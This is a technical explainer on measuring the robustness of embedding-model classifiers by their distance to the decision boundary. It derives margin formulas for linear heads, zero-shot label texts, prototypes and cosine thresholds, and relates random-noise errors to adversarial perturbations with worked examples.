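# Distance to the decision boundary as a measure of robustness in embedding models

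## Embedding models, decision boundaries and perturbations

An embedding model is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, recording or sentence, into a fixed-length list of numbers. This list, called the input's embedding, is a point in a space with one dimension for each number. Training places inputs that are alike in some useful respect close together. A much simpler rule then uses the point's position to classify the input, for example by deciding whether a recording contains the word "stop" or whether two photographs show the same person. The decision boundary is the set of places in the space where the assigned class changes.

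The farther a point is from the decision boundary, the farther it can move before its class changes. This distance, called the margin, is therefore treated as a measure of robustness, meaning how well a decision withstands changes to the input. But a margin of 0.5 could be very large or negligible, depending on how far an ordinary disturbance of the input moves the point.

### The encoder

The encoder is the network that maps an input to its embedding. The number of values in an embedding varies widely. *FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015), which presents a face recognition system from Google, uses 128 for each face, while *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) uses 16 for handwritten digits. Many encoders rescale every embedding to length 1, which puts all of them on the surface of a sphere. According to Liu, Jiang and colleagues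 (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, this keeps an embedding's length from affecting the tasks that use it.

Large encoders are expensive to train, so engineers usually train one on broad data, freeze it (stop changing its weights) and add a small component on top for each task. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025), which presents an image encoder from Meta, points out that this saves computation because the image passes through the network once and several tasks share the result. Adapting the encoder itself loses that saving. *PMT* (2026) notes that in image segmentation, an encoder with weights updated for one task no longer serves any other, so a product with several tasks needs a separate copy for each. *IRIS* (2026), a study of vision encoders, tests frozen encoders on nine tasks, including classification, depth estimation and pose, and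 trains only a small head for each.

### Four readouts

The rule that turns an embedding into a class is the readout. Four kinds cover most of what people do with embeddings.

The most common head is linear. In a voice-controlled lamp that must tell "on" from "off", for example, the head stores a list of weights w and an offset b for each word. It scores an embedding z as w·z + b, multiplying each number in the embedding by its weight, adding up the results and then adding the offset. The head predicts the class with the highest score, or logit. Two classes score equally on a flat surface, called a hyperplane, and training on labelled examples determines where that surface lies. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, put heads of this kind on frozen speech encoders to recognise keywords,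 intentions, speakers and emotions.

Zero-shot classification replaces the labelled examples with words. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, an image encoder and a text encoder trained together on 400 million image-text pairs so that a picture and its caption receive similar embeddings. To sort holiday pictures into beaches and mountains, one embeds the phrases "a photo of a beach" and "a photo of a mountain" and gives each picture the label whose embedding is closer by cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Radford and colleagues point out that this is still a linear classifier, with weights generated by the text encoder. The wording of the labels therefore determines where the decision boundary lies. One of their examples is a pet dataset with the class "boxer", which a text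 encoder without context could as easily match to an athlete as to a dog.

The third kind, the nearest class prototype, can be used with only a few examples per class, such as five photographs of each local bird species. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, average the embeddings of each class's examples to get a prototype c, then give a new input with embedding z the class of the nearest prototype. With squared Euclidean distance, this rule is also linear. The squared distance from z to c expands to z·z − 2c·z + c·c, and the first term is the same for every class, so the nearest prototype is the one with the highest value of 2c·z − c·c. This is a linear head with weights 2c and offset −c·c. It needs no further training, and *A Closer Look at Prototype Classifier for Few-shot Image Classification* (2021) states that it works on top of any trained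 encoder.

The last kind is a similarity threshold, which a phone can use to recognise its owner's face. The phone embeds the new picture and unlocks if the distance to a stored embedding is below a set value. In an illustration with difficult poses and lighting, Schroff and colleagues show that a threshold of 1.1 classifies every pair correctly, on a scale of squared distance from 0 to 4. Other systems use cosine similarity, and the formula in *ScoreShield* (2026) converts a squared distance of 1.1 to a cosine of 1 − 1.1/2, or 0.45. The boundary is a sphere around the stored embedding, and someone has to choose a radius large enough to admit the owner but small enough to keep out strangers. *Position* (2026), a paper on age estimation from faces, states that the best face recognition systems reject under 1% of genuine pairs while accepting only 0.01% of impostor pairs.

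### The boundary belongs to the encoder and readout together

An encoder only produces points. The decision boundary comes from a readout, which divides the space into regions for outcomes such as "boxer" or a match. Every margin therefore depends on both the encoder and the readout, and the same encoder can have a large margin under one readout and a small one under another.

When a model decides whether two inputs match by applying a threshold to their embedding distance, the distance to the decision boundary depends on how the threshold is chosen. Viotto, Samonek and colleagues (2026), in *How Far is Too Far?*, trained encoders to judge whether two pictures show the same thing and compared ways of choosing the threshold. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a method that balances the two error rates on labelled pairs gave a threshold of 1.14. A method that places the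 threshold at the low point between the two peaks in the distribution of distances gave 0.43. Both reached 99% accuracy. With the same encoder and pictures, a matching pair at a distance of 0.3 is therefore 0.84 inside the first threshold and 0.13 inside the second.

Khan and colleagues tested the same point more carefully. They trained a small encoder on MNIST with a linear head, froze it, and fitted two more readouts to the frozen embeddings: a support vector machine, a linear classifier chosen to keep its boundary far from the examples, and a set of learned prototypes, one per digit. Accuracy hardly differed, at 98.2%, 98.3% and 97.8%. They then searched for the smallest change to each image that flips the predicted digit. The average size of this change was 0.91 for the linear head, 0.91 for the support vector machine and 1.57 for the prototypes, so changing only the readout raised the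 average by about 70%. The search can miss smaller changes, and it may miss more of them for one readout than another, so the exact ratio is somewhat uncertain.

Experiments on speech encoders provide similar evidence. Mousavi and colleagues trained encoders to resist perturbations, froze them, and then refitted only the linear heads, pushing the decision boundaries away from the clean training examples. Robust accuracy, the share of recordings classified correctly under every attack they tried, rose by an average of 4.0 percentage points across three encoders and four tasks. Accuracy on clean recordings fell by 1.1 points.

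When label texts define the classes, the boundary can move even if the image does not change. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* (2026) describes two captions that split the space of images along a flat boundary. Noise in the caption embeddings shifts that boundary, and the shift matters more for images far from the captions. The ranking of encoders can also depend on the readout. In a comparison in *LeVLJEPA* (2026), the encoders with better zero-shot accuracy performed worse as frozen front ends for a language model. That result concerns accuracy, not margins, but it is a good reason to distrust any claim that one encoder is more robust than another regardless of the readout.

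### Kinds of perturbation

A perturbation is any change to an input that should not affect its class. Researchers study several kinds, and a model can be robust to one but fail badly on another.

An adversarial perturbation is the most damaging change that an attacker, or a search procedure standing in for one, can find within a size limit. Mousavi and colleagues tested keyword spotting with an ordinary frozen encoder, Wav2Vec2, and measured 95.2% accuracy on clean speech and 5.5% under attack. The attacks had to stay 30 decibels below the speech, which limited their amplitude to about 3% of the speech's amplitude.

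Liu and colleagues tested nine common edits, which are changes that pictures undergo in ordinary use, including JPEG compression, brightness, contrast and several kinds of blur. CLIP's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fell from 68.4% to 59.0% under glass blur, the worst of the nine, but only to 67.3% under changes of contrast. Glass blur lowered the accuracy of a different encoder with a linear head by 3.7 points, compared with 9.4 for CLIP. Because both the encoder and the readout differed, we can't tell from these figures which of them caused the smaller drop.

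Random noise is on the same list, and it lowered CLIP's score by 2.4 points. Unlike an attack, which is aimed at the decision boundary, noise has no preferred direction and reaches the boundary only by chance.

Paraphrase is the equivalent perturbation for text. "Cancel my order" and "please call off my order" should be assigned to the same class. The only obvious way to measure the size of the change is by how far the embedding moves. In zero-shot classification, the labels can also be paraphrased. Radford and colleagues raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points by replacing bare class names with "A photo of a" followed by the name. This rewording moves the decision boundaries but leaves the image embeddings unchanged.

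For images and sound, the size of a change depends on the norm used to measure it. Suppose a perturbation raises one pixel of a two-pixel picture by 0.3 and lowers the other by 0.4. The l2 norm is the straight-line length, √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5, and the l-infinity norm is the largest single change, 0.4. The gap between the norms grows quickly as more pixels change, so a margin in one norm must be converted before it can be compared with a limit in the other. Changing each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST image by 0.2 gives an l-infinity norm of 0.2 and an l2 norm of 5.6. That is about six times the l2 change of 0.91 that flips the average digit in the experiment of Khan and colleagues. It is therefore unsurprising that their ordinary models fell to almost zero accuracy under a strong attack with an l-infinity limit of 0.2.

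### Three margins

The term "margin" can refer to three different quantities. The embedding margin is the distance in embedding space from an embedding to the nearest decision boundary. The input margin is the size of the smallest change to the input that changes the predicted class, measured in units of pixel or sound-sample values. The logit margin is the highest class score minus the second highest, so it is not a distance.

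The logit margin is the easiest to get, since the scores are already available, and it carries some information. If the top two scores are 5 and 3, the margin is 2, and the prediction stays the same as long as no score moves by 1 or more. *FragileFlow* (2026) proves the general rule that every score can move by less than half the margin without changing the prediction, because in the worst case the top score falls while the second rises. But the scale of the scores is arbitrary. Multiplying all the weights and offsets of a linear head by ten raises the margin from 2 to 20 but, as Mousavi and colleagues observe of such rescaling, does not move the boundary.

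That trick doesn't affect the embedding margin, because the embedding margin measures where the boundary is. But an encoder with no limit on its sensitivity can turn a tiny change in the image into a large jump in embedding space, so an image can have a large embedding margin and a very small input margin. The input margin is usually the one people care about, and for a deep network it is also the hardest to compute.

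### From support vector machines to deep networks

The margin began as a way of choosing between boundaries. If a flat surface can separate two groups of points, many such surfaces usually can. In the early 1960s Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis proposed choosing the one farthest from the nearest points on either side. This is the maximum-margin rule behind the support vector machine. In 1992 Bernhard Boser, Isabelle Guyon and Vapnik extended it to curved boundaries by implicitly mapping the data into a higher-dimensional space and drawing the flat surface there. In 1995 Corinna Cortes and Vapnik published a relaxed version of the rule that tolerates some points on the wrong side. Today's linear head on a frozen encoder has much the same structure as the 1992 method, except that its map is learned rather than chosen.

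Early work on margins aimed to improve accuracy on new data. When Koby Crammer and colleagues defined a margin for prototype classifiers in 2002, they too wanted to bound the error on unseen examples. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to notice could flip the predictions of deep networks. Distance to the decision boundary then became useful as a measure of robustness as well, and researchers began training deep networks to increase it. In 2020, as Khan and colleagues recount, Sascha Saralajew and colleagues proved that Crammer's margin is also a lower bound on the size of any perturbation that changes a prototype classifier's prediction. The bound holds in the space where the prototypes lie. If the classifier uses an encoder, that is the embedding space, so the bound does not cover changes to the input image.

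"Margin" has another meaning, which causes confusion. Networks that compare pairs are often trained with a margin, meaning a gap that training tries to create between matching and non-matching pairs. This margin is a setting rather than a measurement, and training may not achieve it. When Viotto and colleagues used their training margin directly as the decision threshold, average accuracy was 93% with embeddings rescaled to length 1 and 50%, no better than chance, without rescaling.

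## How the distance is computed in embedding space

The readout that follows an encoder is usually linear, even though the encoder itself can have hundreds of layers, so the decision boundary in embedding space consists of flat pieces. Finding the distance from a point to a flat surface takes one division. The embedding margin therefore takes little compute and, for most readouts, is exact.

### The formula for a linear head

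A linear head gives an embedding z the score sᵢ = wᵢ·z + bᵢ for class i. If the head assigns z to class i, the distance to the boundary with class j is the shortest distance z must move for sⱼ to equal sᵢ.

Moving z by a vector η changes the gap sᵢ − sⱼ by (wᵢ − wⱼ)·η. The offsets play no part in this change because they do not depend on z. For a given length of η, a dot product is largest when the two vectors point the same way, and it then equals the product of their lengths. The gap can therefore shrink by at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ for each unit that z moves, where the double bars denote length. It shrinks that fast only if z moves straight against wᵢ − wⱼ. The shortest move that closes the gap has length

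dᵢⱼ = (sᵢ − sⱼ) / ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖

The embedding margin is the smallest of these distances over all rival classes.

With three or more classes, some other class may score higher than both i and j at a point where i and j tie, in which case the point is not on the edge of class j's region. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* (2022) therefore adds the condition that no other class scores higher. Suppose an embedding has a single coordinate x, currently at 0, and three classes have scores 0, x − 1 and 2x − 3. Classes 1 and 3 tie at x = 1.5, but class 2 scores higher there, at 0.5, and class 3 does not reach class 2's score until x = 2. The formula gives 1.5 as the distance to class 3's region, which is actually 2.

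The embedding margin does not have this problem. Liu and Qin (2023), in *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector*, prove that the formula gives a lower bound on the distance to every class and the exact distance to the closest one. Consider the straight path from z to the nearest surface where class i ties with a rival. The path crosses no other such surface, because all of them are at least as far away, so no class scores higher at its endpoint than the two that tie.

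The formula is also fast. The head already computes the scores to make its prediction, and the denominators depend only on the head, so one can compute and store them once. On a ten-class image classifier, Liu and Qin measured 0.53 milliseconds per image whether or not they computed the distances. Estimating the distances by iterative search instead took 992 milliseconds. The formula's relative error was below 1.5%.

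The computed distance can slightly underestimate robustness, because many networks end in layers that replace negative values with zero. *Decision boundaries and convex hulls in the feature space* points out that the embeddings of these networks have no negative coordinates. If the nearest boundary point has a negative coordinate, no input can map to it, and the nearest reachable boundary point is farther away.

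When the prediction is wrong, replacing i with the true class gives a negative value, called the signed margin. Its absolute value is a lower bound on how far z would have to move for the head to classify it correctly.

The distance above is measured in the l2 norm. For another norm, the denominator must change to the dual norm, which is the largest possible dot product between wᵢ − wⱼ and a movement of size 1. The l2 norm is its own dual. A movement of size 1 in the l-infinity norm can change every coordinate by up to 1, so the dot product is largest when every coordinate changes by exactly 1, with the same sign as the matching coordinate of wᵢ − wⱼ. The dot product is then the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of wᵢ − wⱼ, which is its l1 norm. If the movement has size 1 in the l1 norm instead, the dot product is largest when only one coordinate changes, the one where wᵢ − wⱼ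 has the largest absolute value, so the dual of l1 is l-infinity. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) gives the general rule that for a movement in the lp norm with p above 1, the denominator uses the lq norm with q = p/(p − 1).

### An example with three classes

Let z = (0.8, 0.6, 0), and let a head without offsets have the class vectors w₁ = (1, 0, 0), w₂ = (0.9, −0.2, 0.387) and w₃ = (0, 0.917, 0.4). All four vectors have length 1, up to rounding. Class 1 has the highest score, 0.80.

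| Rival | Score | Gap to class 1 | ‖w₁ − wⱼ‖ | Distance (l2) | Distance (l-infinity) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class 2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.291 |
| Class 3 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 1.414 | 0.177 | 0.108 |

Class 2 has the second-highest logit, 0.20 below the top class. The nearest decision boundary, however, is with class 3, which ranks third, and it is less than half as far away as the boundary with class 2.

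This happens because w₁ and w₂ point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.9. Movements that lower the score of class 1 mostly lower the score of class 2 as well, so the gap between the two scores closes by at most 0.447 per unit of movement. Because w₁ and w₃ are at right angles, the gap between the scores of classes 1 and 3 can close by up to 1.414 per unit.

Moving 0.177 from z along the shortest path to the boundary with class 3 confirms the answer. The move ends at (0.675, 0.714, 0.050), where classes 1 and 3 both score 0.675. Class 2 scores 0.484 there, which is 0.19 lower, and this gap is almost as large as it was at the start.

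### When the logit margin can replace the distance

If every pair of class vectors is the same distance C apart, every denominator is C, and the embedding margin is the logit margin divided by C. This is always true with two classes, because there is only one pair.

If the class vectors are not equally spaced, the class with the second-highest logit may not be the one with the nearest boundary, as in the example. Even when it is, two inputs with the same logit margin can be at different distances from the boundary. A margin of 0.2 puts an input 0.447 from the boundary if the two class vectors are 0.447 apart, but only 0.141 from it if they are at right angles.

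The class vectors in trained heads are fairly close to equally spaced. *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty* (2021) examined the final layers of several image classifiers and found class vectors of similar length, with a cosine near −1/(K − 1) between any two of the K classes. For ten classes with vectors of length r, this puts each pair about 1.49r apart. The pattern is weaker with many classes, because related ones such as dog breeds have somewhat similar vectors. If two breeds in a 1,000-class head have a cosine of 0.3, their vectors are 1.18r apart, compared with 1.41r for an unrelated pair. The same score gap then corresponds to a distance to the boundary about 20% larger for the two breeds than for the unrelated pair.

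That is a mild distortion, and Ngnawé and colleagues found that replacing the exact distance with the logit margin made little difference in picking out vulnerable inputs. They prefer the logit margin because, by their account, it takes microseconds, while searching through all the rivals can take a second. Liu and Qin's timings suggest that storing the denominators removes most of that extra time, so there may be little reason to accept the approximation.

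### Why larger logits do not mean a larger distance

Scaling up a linear head enlarges the logit margin but not the distance, because the factor multiplies both the score gap and ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ and so cancels. It does change the model's confidence, which is computed with the softmax function by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. With the scores 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55, class 1 gets a probability of 0.385. Scaling the head by 10 raises this to 0.82, and scaling it by 100 brings it within about two billionths of 1, while the distance to the nearest boundary stays at 0.177.

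Zero-shot classifiers like CLIP rescale their scores. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Zero-Shot CLIP with Confidence-Aware Weighting* (2025) explains that the model divides each cosine similarity by a temperature before applying softmax. A temperature of 0.01 multiplies every score by 100. A confidence of 99% therefore depends on the temperature as much as on the image, so one can't infer a distance from it.

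The usual training loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the true class. If class 1 is correct in the example, the loss is 0.95 at the original scale, 0.20 after multiplication by 10, and practically zero after multiplication by 100. So once an input is on the right side of the boundary, training can reduce the loss by making the weights longer, without moving the boundary. Liu and Chan (2022) argue in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness From The Perspective of Effective Margin Regularization* that ordinary training does this. As the loss approaches zero, so does its gradient, and training then does little to move the boundary farther from the input.

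Liu and Chan use the "effective margin" to measure what training achieves apart from scale. For each rival class, they divide the gap between the true class's score and the rival's by the length of the difference between their weight vectors, then take the smallest value over all rivals. This has the same form as the embedding margin, but they apply it to the input. They can do so because a network made of piecewise linear parts computes its scores at any single input x as a linear function, W(x)x + b(x), so the rows of W(x) can serve as class vectors. The effective margin is a true distance only if the network keeps that same linear function all the way to the boundary.

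They then trained a small network on MNIST with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on the size of the weights. With a penalty of 0.0001, the network classified 98.3% of test images correctly, but only 4.7% under attack, and the average effective margin was 0.79. With a penalty of 0.01, clean accuracy fell slightly to 96.5%, while accuracy under attack rose to 48.4% and the average effective margin to 1.31. Penalising the lengths of the local weight vectors directly gave 97.5% clean accuracy, 87.6% accuracy under attack and an average effective margin of 2.24.

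These results fit the idea that cross-entropy training leaves the distance smaller than it could be. They do not isolate the scale of the scores as the cause, because weight decay affects more than scale. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the same hundredfold increase in weight decay raised the effective margin from 0.23 to 0.41 but lowered clean accuracy by 27 points.

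Liu and Chan stopped training after 50 passes through MNIST, as a practitioner might, when the distance could still have been increased considerably. This does not contradict the 2019 proof by Kaifeng Lyu and Jian Li that, for networks whose outputs scale with their weights, gradient descent eventually increases a margin corrected for the size of the weights. Their theorem describes where training leads if it continues indefinitely.

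### Embeddings of unit length

The embedding margin depends on the scale of the embeddings. If an encoder doubles all its embeddings and the readout adjusts to match, every distance doubles, but no decision becomes more robust. Encoders that rescale embeddings to length 1 avoid this problem. However, their embeddings all lie on the surface of a sphere, and the straight line from z to the boundary leaves that surface. In the three-class example, the tie point (0.675, 0.714, 0.050) has length 0.984, so it lies inside the sphere.

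Without offsets this is easy to repair. Stretching the tie point back to length 1 multiplies all its scores by the same factor, so the tie survives. The boundary on the sphere is a great circle, like the equator, and the natural measure of distance is an angle. Tabaghi, Pan and colleagues (2021), in *Linear Classifiers in Product Space Forms*, prove that on a sphere of radius 1 this angle is the arcsine of the dot product between z and a unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. That dot product is the straight-line distance dᵢⱼ, so

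angle = arcsin(dᵢⱼ)

In the example, z is about 10 degrees from the boundary with class 3 and 27 degrees from the boundary with class 2. A larger distance always gives a larger angle, so the nearest boundary is the same by either measure. For small margins, the distance and the angle in radians are also nearly equal. A distance of 0.177, for example, corresponds to an angle of 0.178 radians.

A head with offsets needs a correction because its boundary on the sphere is a smaller circle, like a line of latitude. The angle to the boundary is arcsin(u·z) + arcsin(c), where u is the unit vector along wᵢ − wⱼ and c is (bᵢ − bⱼ)/‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖. If c is greater than 1, the flat surface misses the sphere, and class i scores higher than class j for every embedding of length 1.

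### Label texts as class vectors

In zero-shot classification the class vectors are text embeddings of length 1, and there are no offsets, so the arcsine formula applies directly. *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?* notes that choosing the text with the highest cosine is the same as choosing the nearest one. This holds because the squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 minus twice their cosine.

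By the same identity, two label texts with cosine k are √(2 − 2k) apart. Equal spacing is a poor assumption because the text encoder wasn't trained to spread out this particular list of labels. The embeddings of "a photo of a spaniel" and "a photo of a terrier" are likely to be much closer to each other than either is to the embedding of "a photo of a bus". The three-class example has this structure, with w₁ and w₂ as the two breeds and w₃ as the bus. A spaniel picture can have "terrier" as its runner-up and still be closer to the boundary with "bus", so it is worth computing the distance to the boundary with every other label.

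Some systems describe each class in several ways and average the text embeddings, as in *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025). The average of different unit vectors is shorter than 1, so two descriptions with a cosine of 0.8 have an average of length 0.95. If the system compares cosines, one must rescale each average to length 1 before using it in the formula. Otherwise, the formula measures the distance to a different boundary from the one the system uses. The distances also apply only to the current wording of the labels.

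### Prototypes and nearest neighbours

The boundary between two prototypes cᵢ and cⱼ is their perpendicular bisector, the flat surface that crosses the line between them at its midpoint and at a right angle. Substituting the prototype weights 2c and offsets −c·c into the formula for a linear head gives the distance that appears in Voráček and Hein (2022), *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*:

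dᵢⱼ = (‖z − cⱼ‖² − ‖z − cᵢ‖²) / (2‖cᵢ − cⱼ‖)

If the prototypes are at (0, 0) and (4, 0) and the embedding is at (1, 2), the squared distances are 5 and 13. The margin is their difference divided by twice the distance between the prototypes, (13 − 5)/(2 × 4) = 1. This matches the distance from the embedding to the boundary, which is the vertical line x = 2.

A simpler figure is half the difference between the two unsquared distances, here (3.61 − 2.24)/2, or about 0.68. When z moves, its distance to its own prototype grows by at most the length of the move, and its distance to the rival shrinks by at most the same length, so the classification cannot change if z moves less than half the difference. This is Crammer's margin for prototype classifiers, which Khan and colleagues call the hypothesis margin. Voráček and Hein prove that the bisector distance is never smaller than this margin. The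 two are equal when z lies on the line segment between the prototypes, but elsewhere the half-difference can greatly underestimate the distance to the boundary. However, it works for any measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, even if the boundary is curved.

With several prototypes per class, the boundary is made up of pieces of the bisectors between prototypes of different classes. To cross into another class, z must move closer to one of that class's prototypes than to every prototype of its own class, so crossing one bisector may not be enough. Suppose class A has prototypes at (0, 0) and (2, 1), class B has one at (4, 0), and z is at (0, 0). The bisector between (0, 0) and (4, 0) is 2 away from z, at the point (2, 0). But that point is 1 away from A's other prototype and 2 away from B's, so it still belongs to A. The nearest boundary point is (2.2, −1.1), at a distance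 of 2.46 from z.

To handle this, Voráček and Hein compute, for each rival prototype, the distance from z to the farthest bisector it must cross, then take the smallest of these distances over all rivals. The result is always a lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. It is exact if the nearest point to z on the selected bisector is at least as close to the rival as to every prototype of z's own class, which they found is often the case. In the example above, the bound is 2.46.

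Nearest-neighbour classification is the extreme case, because every labelled example acts as a prototype. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) showed in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* that an earlier shortcut, which searched only along straight lines from z to examples of other classes, can overstate the distance by an arbitrarily large factor. Their exact method finds, for each example of another class, the shortest move that brings z closer to that example than to any example of z's own class, and then takes the shortest of these moves.

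These problems can be solved quickly because few of the constraints affect the solution. In a sample of the problems on MNIST, each had about 7,600 constraints on average, of which only about 50 determined the solution. Wang and colleagues used this to solve all the problems for an input in 3 seconds, whereas a commercial solver took 20 seconds for a single problem with 6,000 examples. The method does not extend well to classifiers in which several neighbours vote, because the number of constraints grows exponentially with the number of voters. For larger numbers of voters, Wang and colleagues compute only upper and lower bounds.

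### A cosine threshold

A system that checks whether two embeddings match uses a threshold t instead of competing classes. It accepts a pair if their cosine is at least t, so the accepted embeddings form a circular cap on the sphere, centred on the stored embedding. The angle between two unit vectors is the arccosine of their dot product, so the margin is the difference between arccos(t) and the angle between the pair. With the threshold of 0.45 from the face recognition example, the edge of the cap is 63.3 degrees from its centre. A pair with a cosine of 0.70 is 45.6 degrees apart, which leaves a margin of 17.7 degrees.

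Subtracting the cosines instead of the angles gives a misleading scale. A drop in cosine from 0.99 to 0.95 requires a movement of 10.1 degrees, while an equal drop from 0.45 to 0.41 requires only 2.5 degrees. Systems with different thresholds can therefore be compared in degrees but not in cosine differences.

The calculation also assumes that the stored embedding is fixed. If both pictures can be perturbed, each embedding has to move only half the margin, so a shift of 8.9 degrees in each, in opposite directions, is enough to break the match.

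## Why a larger distance makes perturbation errors harder

A perturbation of the input moves its embedding from z to z + η. Whether the class changes depends on the length and direction of the displacement η. No displacement shorter than the margin can change the class, and even longer ones leave it unchanged in most directions.

### The worst case

Suppose a linear head assigns z to class i with an embedding margin of m. For each rival class j, the gap sᵢ − sⱼ starts at m‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ or more, because m is the distance from z to the nearest boundary between class i and a rival. The gap shrinks by at most ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ for each unit that z moves. If the perturbation η of z is shorter than m, every gap therefore stays positive, and the head still predicts class i.

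The margin m is the largest distance within which no displacement changes the class. Let j be the class with the nearest boundary, and move z by m + t, where t is small and positive, in the direction opposite to wᵢ − wⱼ. The score gap between the two classes falls from m‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖ to −t‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, so class j now scores higher than class i. In the three-class example, where m is 0.177, no displacement of length 0.17 changes the class, but one of length 0.18 directly toward the boundary with class 3 does.

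The guarantee also holds for curved boundaries if the scores change continuously. A straight path from z to a point in another class must then pass through a point where two classes tie for the highest score. That point lies on the decision boundary, at least m away from z, so the path is at least m long.

A perturbation can flip an embedding with a larger margin and leave one with a smaller margin unflipped. Suppose one embedding is 0.1 from a boundary on its left, another is 0.2 from a boundary on its right, and no other boundary is near. A shift of 0.25 to the right flips only the second, although its margin is twice as large. The margin is the length of the shortest displacement that could flip an embedding, so ranking embeddings by margin may not predict which ones a particular perturbation will flip.

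### The same argument for scores

*FragileFlow* gives a rule that a prediction stays the same as long as every class score changes by less than half the logit margin. The rule requires only the class scores and works for any kind of model. It holds even if another class overtakes the runner-up, because no class's score can rise by more than this limit.

For a linear head, this rule is more conservative than the distance. In the three-class example, each class vector has length 1, so a displacement of length r can change any score by up to r. With a logit margin of 0.20, the rule therefore guarantees the prediction only for displacements shorter than 0.10, although the true limit is 0.177. The guarantee is smaller because the rule allows for the top score falling by r while a rival's score rises by r, which a single displacement can cause only if the two class vectors point in opposite directions.

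*FragileFlow* also tests whether training against small margins reduces errors. Its training penalty applies mainly to examples whose margin under perturbation is negative or small, and it grows with the probability the model assigns to wrong answers. Because score scales differ between models, the cutoff for "small" is the 25th percentile of each model's margins on held-out perturbed examples. The paper adds this penalty to three existing training methods, for three language models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. The test perturbations were typos, distracting text and format changes. Accuracy on the worst-affected answer option rose in 16 of the 18 comparisons, in one case from 26.7% to 36.1%. Many of the other gains were smaller than the variation between training runs. A second penalty also trained the model to give similar outputs for clean and perturbed questions, so larger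 margins may not explain the whole improvement.

### Random noise

Now suppose the displacement is random. Isotropic Gaussian noise adds an independent, normally distributed amount to each coordinate of the embedding, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. Only the part of the noise that points straight at a flat boundary brings z closer to it. That part is itself normally distributed with standard deviation s, however many dimensions the space has. The noise crosses a boundary at distance m when this part exceeds m, so

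chance of crossing = Φ(−m/s)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t.

The length of the noise, by contrast, grows with the dimension. Each squared coordinate averages s², so in d dimensions the length is about s√d. With the margin of 0.177 from the three-class example, s = 0.05, and a 768-dimensional embedding, the noise has a length of about 1.39. This is almost eight times the margin, but the noise crosses the boundary in only about 1 case in 5,000. A displacement of the same length aimed at the boundary would cross it every time.

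The chance of crossing falls very quickly as the margin grows. With the same noise, halving the margin raises the chance to 1 in 26, and doubling it lowers the chance to less than 1 in a trillion.

With several rival classes, the chance of an error is at least the chance of crossing the nearest boundary and at most the sum of the chances of crossing each boundary. In the three-class example, the boundary with class 2 is far enough away to add almost nothing. But if a 1,000-class head had all its boundaries at a distance of 0.177, the sum would be about 20%. Two embeddings with the same margin can therefore have quite different error rates under noise.

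One can also use the formula to estimate the distance when the error rate is known. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example for images with 3,072 pixel values. If noise with s = 0.1 causes a linear classifier to make errors 1% of the time, the boundary is only 0.23 from the original image, while the typical noisy image is 5.54 from it. A small error rate under large random changes therefore means that a much smaller, well-aimed change would also cause an error.

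Ford and colleagues checked this on deep image classifiers, whose boundaries in pixel space need not be flat. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time and then searched for the nearest misclassified image. Most results were close to the prediction for a flat boundary. The largest deviation came from a network trained on attacked images (adversarial training), whose boundaries were farther away than predicted.

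The estimated distance to the nearest error can be too large if it considers only one wrong class. With noise added, the model labeled one panda picture a "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time, which put the boundary with that class at an estimated distance of 0.246. A search for poodle errors found one at 0.189, reasonably close to the estimate. But a search that allowed any wrong class found an error at 0.024, where the model labeled the picture an "indri", a kind of lemur.

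No boundary shape can remove this link between noise errors and nearby errors. Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to show that, for any error rate below one half, the median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error is at most the distance that the formula gives for a flat boundary.

### How rare the dangerous directions are

Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that for linear classifiers, robustness to random noise exceeds worst-case robustness by a factor proportional to √d. A random direction in d dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction, so a step of length 1 in a random direction typically moves z only about 1/√d toward or away from a given boundary. Reaching the boundary therefore takes a step of about m√d, which is nearly 28 times the margin when d is 768.

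A year later, *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extended the result to nonlinear classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly. It also covers an attacker who can choose the worst change within k randomly chosen dimensions. This attacker needs a change about √(d/k) times the distance to the boundary. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions can therefore flip the class with a change about ten times the minimum, which may still be too small to see in a picture.

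They tested this prediction on four image networks, using 1,000 images for each. As the attacker's share of the dimensions fell from a quarter to a hundredth, the average change needed to flip the class stayed within 10% of the prediction. They also flipped a picture's class to "pineapple" by adding a faint pattern made only of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in different sizes and positions.

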